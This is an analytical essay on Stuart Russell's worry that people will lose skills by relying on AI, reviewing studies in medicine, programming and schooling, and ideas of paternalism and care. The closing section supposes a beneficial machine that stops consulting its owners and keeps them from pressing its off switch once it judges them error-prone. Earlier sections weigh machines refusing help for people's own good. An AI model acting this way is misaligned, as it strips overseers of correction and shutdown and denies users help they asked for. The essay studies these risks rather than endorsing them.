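Researchers can test whether people lose skills when machines help them, at least one skill at a time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower after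 AI was introduced.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, so something besides AI may have changed. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the two groups of patients differed in ways the adjustments may not have fully accounted for. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

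A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of patients before the period and 30.0 percent after it. For the six experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding one fell by 7 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. That range rules out a drop as large as the Polish one, although this measure leaves out smaller polyps.

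Timing may explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using AI. This is good news for hospitals, but it does little to answer Russell, because in his scenario people keep using the machines.

Most of these doctors had also learned their skill long before the AI arrived, and Russell worries mainly about people who never learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to that case. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. All of them had up to 35 minutes, were told to finish as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

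The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

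Quiz scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it do everything averaged 39 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work, so those who asked questions may have been better learners to begin with.

Both groups had the same instructions, but the half of the programmers working without AI had to learn something to finish the tasks. This result supports Russell's third step on a very small scale. It cannot show what a society would do over a century, when it could also change its schools, examinations and laws. Because the quiz came straight after the task, it does not even show whether the AI group would have caught up within a month. Nobody can yet test the fourth step.

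According to Daily Baltic, Russell told ERR in November 2026 that children who hand their thinking over to AI can quickly lose independent mental abilities. None of these studies tested children, so they cannot confirm how quickly this happens. Children are still more of a worry than doctors, because a child who has always used AI may lack the old skill that a doctor can go back to after stopping.

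### Learning without needing to

Chess seems to contradict the third step. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone, but people still study the game for years because they enjoy it or want to win tournaments. Perhaps they would go on learning physics and history in the same way.

Russell argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that societies reward learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes mostly because they would fall apart without learning. When learning is no longer useful, he said, those rewards "might … decay very rapidly". He added that scientific curiosity does not come naturally, since a child who grew up alone in the woods would not try to learn more physics.

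The example of the child in the woods shows that curiosity needs a culture, but not that the culture needs a practical reason. Chess has had a culture for centuries with hardly any practical use. But chess is a game that people can enjoy from the first afternoon, which is not true of organic chemistry. Some knowledge would probably survive as a hobby, but much would not. In the invented community, suppose 100 of the 1,000 people enjoy learning so much that it is worth an extra 8 to them. They will learn, since their return is now above 11. Everyone then gets a shared benefit of 1, compared with 10 if the whole community learned. That is a gain, but the other 900 people would depend on the hobbyists as well as on the machines.

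Earlier tools also made people lose skills, and few people miss those skills. Kallel and El Louadi give the long history of similar alarms as one reason to doubt that knowledge will collapse. They also point out that people may put the effort they save into harder problems, and that solving some of these will add to what everyone knows. Someone who no longer does long division by hand, for example, has more time for statistics.

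This works as long as people are still needed for harder problems. A calculator's user still has to decide which sum to do and what the answer means. In his second step, Russell supposes that machines can do that part too, so the fact that calculators have been harmless is weak evidence about those machines. It is better evidence about the present, because machines cannot yet run a civilization by themselves.

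### Losing influence but not skill

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is that people could lose influence even if they keep their skills. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if no machine ever rebels.

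With enfeeblement, machines still do what people ask, but people no longer know enough to ask for the right things. Enfeeblement and the loss of political influence could each make the other worse. People have less reason to study public affairs if they have no influence, and they are easier to ignore if they don't understand those affairs. Better schools might help with enfeeblement, but they would not make a government need its citizens' work or taxes.

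## Could machines, schools or a change of culture prevent it?

On page 255 Russell imagines a reader who thinks well-designed machines would never let people become feeble. He agrees that such machines would sometimes refuse to help. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said his first principle already covers this, because people want to stay capable. His example was a machine that tells its owner, "You have to tie your shoelaces yourself", as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

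But Russell concedes that people may overrule the machine. A machine built to defer to people, so that they stay in control, will presumably give way even when they insist on help that weakens them.

### Which wish counts?

Suppose a woman moves to Lisbon, hoping to speak Portuguese within a year, and asks her digital assistant to interpret every conversation. If the assistant always agrees, she will understand everybody but learn very little Portuguese. If she were only visiting for the weekend, it would be absurd for the assistant to refuse. Her requests sound the same in both cases, so the assistant needs other evidence, such as what she has said about her plans or whether she later regrets relying on its help.

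Russell discusses such conflicts in chapter 9 but doesn't settle them. On page 242 he recalls Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song and had his sailors tie him to the mast, telling them to ignore his later pleas. The sailors overrode his wishes on his own instructions, so they were not being paternalistic. The woman in Lisbon could likewise tell her assistant on the first day to interpret only in emergencies. Russell suggests on page 243 that machines could learn which ways of changing human preferences people find acceptable.

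Most people will leave no such instructions, so the machine will have to guess what is good for them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, fears that a well-meaning AI could put the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't decide well. Russell's machine is milder because it leaves people to act for themselves, like a parent who won't tie a child's shoelace, instead of taking their decisions away. But that difference depends on what the machine refuses to do. Refusing to tie a shoelace does little harm, but a machine that refused to treat a patient so that people would keep learning medicine would be a tyrant.

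Krook also holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. That seems too strong, since people give up a little autonomy whenever they hire an accountant, and most of them are right to. A machine that refused to give any such help would be following Krook's preferences instead of its owner's.

A machine could also refuse for other people's sake. In the invented community of 1,000 people, anyone who studies ends up 6.99 worse off, while the other 999 gain 9.99 between them. A machine that served only its owner, however wisely, would help the owner avoid studying. A machine that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would refuse, because the community as a whole gains 3 when the owner studies. The refusal would be more like a tax than paternalism, because it would leave the owner worse off for other people's benefit. Given the choice, most owners would buy a machine that served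 only them.

### What happens when a machine holds back

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered freely, and some had a version that gave hints without giving away the answer.

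| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot's score is the average for books and notes plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Students who had practiced with the plain chatbot did 17 percent worse on the exam than those who had used books, but didn't notice that they had learned less. The students given hints thought the chatbot had helped them do better, although they only did as well as those who had used books.

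Students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that its mistakes did less damage than the students' reliance on it. The experiment can't show that the other chatbot was better because it withheld answers, since it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

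A teacher and another staff member also watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website. The students therefore could not get around the chatbot's refusal, whereas Russell worries about people who can. At home, a student who receives a hint can paste the problem into a different chatbot.

Later research suggests that withholding answers matters less in itself. In the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, while their collection had reached 1,686 papers. AI was more likely to help students who used it to understand something than students who had it do the work, but neither use helped consistently. In one experiment they describe, with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation scored higher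 than those who first got encouragement and hints, although the hints made students feel more independent. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers had supplied the guidance for the Turkish hints, whereas the AI had written the American ones.

How students use an AI's answer may matter more than whether they get one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them all without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

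A machine can teach people to do a job instead of doing it for them or refusing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which an AI tutor, with human tutors checking its messages, helped students correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did alone. Its students also did better on the topics that followed. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) sorted 75 studies and found 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or without effect and 10 negative, which made him more hopeful than he had been in January. But Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether the gains last beyond short periods, and enfeeblement would take generations.

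People also have to want to learn. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. An AI mathematics tutor called Goblins did better in Arizona, where half of 6,000 middle school students solved at least two problems a week with it, perhaps because they could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Still, only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week. At the University of Maryland, a researcher randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, and the assistant lowered students' engagement and grades.

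### Rules for chatbots and classrooms

AI companies have started to write rules about dependence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including human agency. But its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and models should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values, so they would take a request for a finished essay as good evidence that the user wants one.

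Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. This is close to Russell's view and has the same gap, because it protects only people who already want to stay capable and say so. OpenAI's study mode, introduced in 2025, offers students questions and hints, but it has a similar limit because a student can turn it off mid-conversation.

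Some schools have tried to remove the temptation. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

Deming thinks unenforceable bans are among the worst policies because they punish honest students. He cites a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 percent on a take-home midterm. When the professor announced a supervised final exam, many dropped the course, and the average on the final fell to 49 percent. The final may have been harder, but a gap that large is hard to explain without AI. Like Russell, Deming uses the story of Ulysses, and he recommends strategic self-restraint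 over giving up AI entirely.

Supervised exams work by giving students back a personal reason to learn. In the invented community, they would restore some of the reward that disappeared along with wages, as long as a good grade led to something people want, such as a job. If machines did every job better than people, a school could still hold the exam, but the culture would have to give students another reason to care about passing it.

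### A modern Sparta

Russell therefore thinks the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". He wants a movement that would turn people toward "autonomy, agency, and ability" and away from self-indulgence and dependency, and likens it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta (pp. 255–256). This would require radical changes in society and a global effort at preference engineering, which means deliberately changing what people want. He adds that, to avoid making things worse, people might need superintelligent machines to help shape the solution and find the right balance for each individual.

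Sparta fits the problem better than Russell explains. A much larger unfree population, the helots, farmed to feed its citizens, who still spent their youth in hard training. But they trained partly because they feared a helot revolt, which is the kind of practical incentive that Russell expects to disappear. The state also took boys from their families at seven, which few parents today would accept.

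Physical exercise is a gentler precedent. When engines took over most heavy work in rich countries, people responded with gyms, school sports and marathons. But the World Health Organization estimated that 31 percent of the world's adults got too little exercise in 2022. A culture can evidently keep up a demanding habit after it stops being necessary, though many people will drop it even when it is good for their health.

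Russell's proposal is hard to reconcile with the caution he urges at the end of chapter 9. On page 245 he warns of the risks of "intentional preference engineering on a global scale", and eleven pages later he recommends it in nearly the same words, without explaining why this case is safe. Chapter 9 describes acceptable ways for preferences to change, such as living in another culture or joining serious debates about morality. Russell calls them "preference-neutral" because nobody can predict which way a person's preferences will move. A campaign for autonomy isn't neutral in this sense, since its purpose is to move everyone's preferences in one direction.

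He has a better defense on page 243. Someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. If most people already want to stay capable, a cultural movement would help them do what they want, and it would hardly count as preference engineering. This defense works for a generation that knows what it stands to lose, but not for people who grew up in the care of machines and never wanted anything else, because a movement would have to create the wish to stay capable in them. The longer people wait, the more such a movement would become the preference engineering Russell warns against.

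Russell could also reply with his point on page 241 that machines inevitably change what people want, because they change people's experiences. That is true, and it means that doing nothing has risks too. But it leaves open which direction to choose and who should choose it.

Using machines to design the movement adds another difficulty, because people who had come to rely on machines for judgment would have to judge the machines' plan for making them less reliant. Good teachers regularly help pupils to need less help, but other people who know the subject can check what the pupils have learned. If everyone had become dependent on machines, nobody could do that checking, so any such plan is much safer while plenty of people can still find fault with it.

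### From catering to caring

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, agrees that the remedy must be partly cultural but thinks Russell has misidentified what people stand to lose. The greatest loss, in Rousse's view, would be the capacity to care, meaning to find that things matter and to act accordingly. He divides it into four skills that people keep only by practicing them:

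- Receptivity is being open to things that unexpectedly turn out to matter. A dating app that preselects the options leaves less room for this.
- Articulation is putting a vague concern into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organize against something they had long put up with.
- Commitment under uncertainty is devoting oneself to a person or a project without any guarantee that it will work out.
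- Coordination is making requests and promises, holding one another to them and repairing the damage when someone fails.

If an assistant writes the difficult letter, recommends the best option and arranges the meeting, its user loses the chance to practice. Rousse calls this catering and wants designers to aim for caring instead. When someone upset about work asks for a complaint to send to the boss, a catering assistant writes it, while a caring one first helps the person work out what is wrong.

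Rousse discusses the writer Brian Christian's account of AI as caregiving. In Rousse's summary, engineers have moved from specifying a machine's behavior by hand to training the machine on human demonstrations and judgments, which is a little like raising a child. Later the roles may reverse, with machines looking after people. A good carer often goes against what someone wants in the moment to help them flourish, and Christian thinks machines could enfeeble people by spoiling them instead. This brings back the problem of paternalism, because a carer who acts on someone's "higher" purposes has to decide what those purposes are.

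Russell could answer that his account already includes care. He defines preferences over whole future lives (pp. 236–237), so if a life in which nothing matters is bad, a beneficial machine has to consider that. He also allows that people may not know their preferences until they try things, as when someone discovers a liking for durian, a strong-smelling fruit. An assistant that made every choice for its owner would prevent such discoveries. It would also lose evidence, since it learns what people want from their choices.

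Rousse also argues that people create values by living with one another and making commitments, and that values do not exist before people care about things. Russell would find this claim harder to accommodate. If it is right, a machine that is uncertain about someone's preferences may be uncertain about something that does not exist yet, and its own conduct will help determine what those preferences become. Russell's first principle gives the machine little guidance about that.

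Rousse offers no measurements, and he admits that care is morally neutral and that drug cartels have it too. His four skills also cannot replace the knowledge that Russell worries about. People could care deeply about their neighbors and keep every promise even if none of them knew how to make a vaccine. They would live better than the passengers in *WALL-E* but depend just as much on machines.

### Who can use the off switch?

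Russell returns to the shoelaces on the last page of the chapter. A child learns that the parent could tie them but chooses not to, and Russell asks whether far superior machines will treat humans that way forever. He suspects not, partly because "children cannot switch their parents off". He writes that people will not be pets or zoo animals either, and that nothing in the present world really resembles the relationship they will have with beneficial machines.

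The switch is a real difference, but its value depends on the judgment of the person holding it. In the hotel example, asking the owner is worthwhile only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than the machine, so the owner's judgment has to improve as the machine does. The illustration below uses the same payoffs, with invented probabilities, to show what happens if the owners' judgment gets worse instead.

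| Generation | Owner's chance of misjudging | Machine's chance of being wrong | Value of asking | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.40 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.25 | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 8 |

The machine stops asking in the third generation, although the owners still judge correctly three times out of four. They have no obvious reason to complain, because their bookings are better than their grandparents' were. Similarly, once owners press the off switch at the wrong times more often than the machine makes mistakes, a machine whose only goal is to benefit them has a reason to stop them from pressing it. A loving parent would likewise keep an off switch out of reach of a toddler who would use it to switch the parent off at bedtime.

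Engineers could instead make the machine obey its off switch whatever it calculates. People would then keep control, but they would be no better at judging when to use it. Switching the machines off could also do more harm than whatever they were doing wrong, if they run the farms, hospitals and power grid and no people know how to.

The switch would stay useful only if enough people kept practicing work that machines do better. For example, Bastani and colleagues note that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less, so that they can still fly safely when it fails. Pilots can practice in a simulator with an instructor who knows what they should have done. People who oversee machines more intelligent than themselves would have no such instructor, except perhaps another machine.
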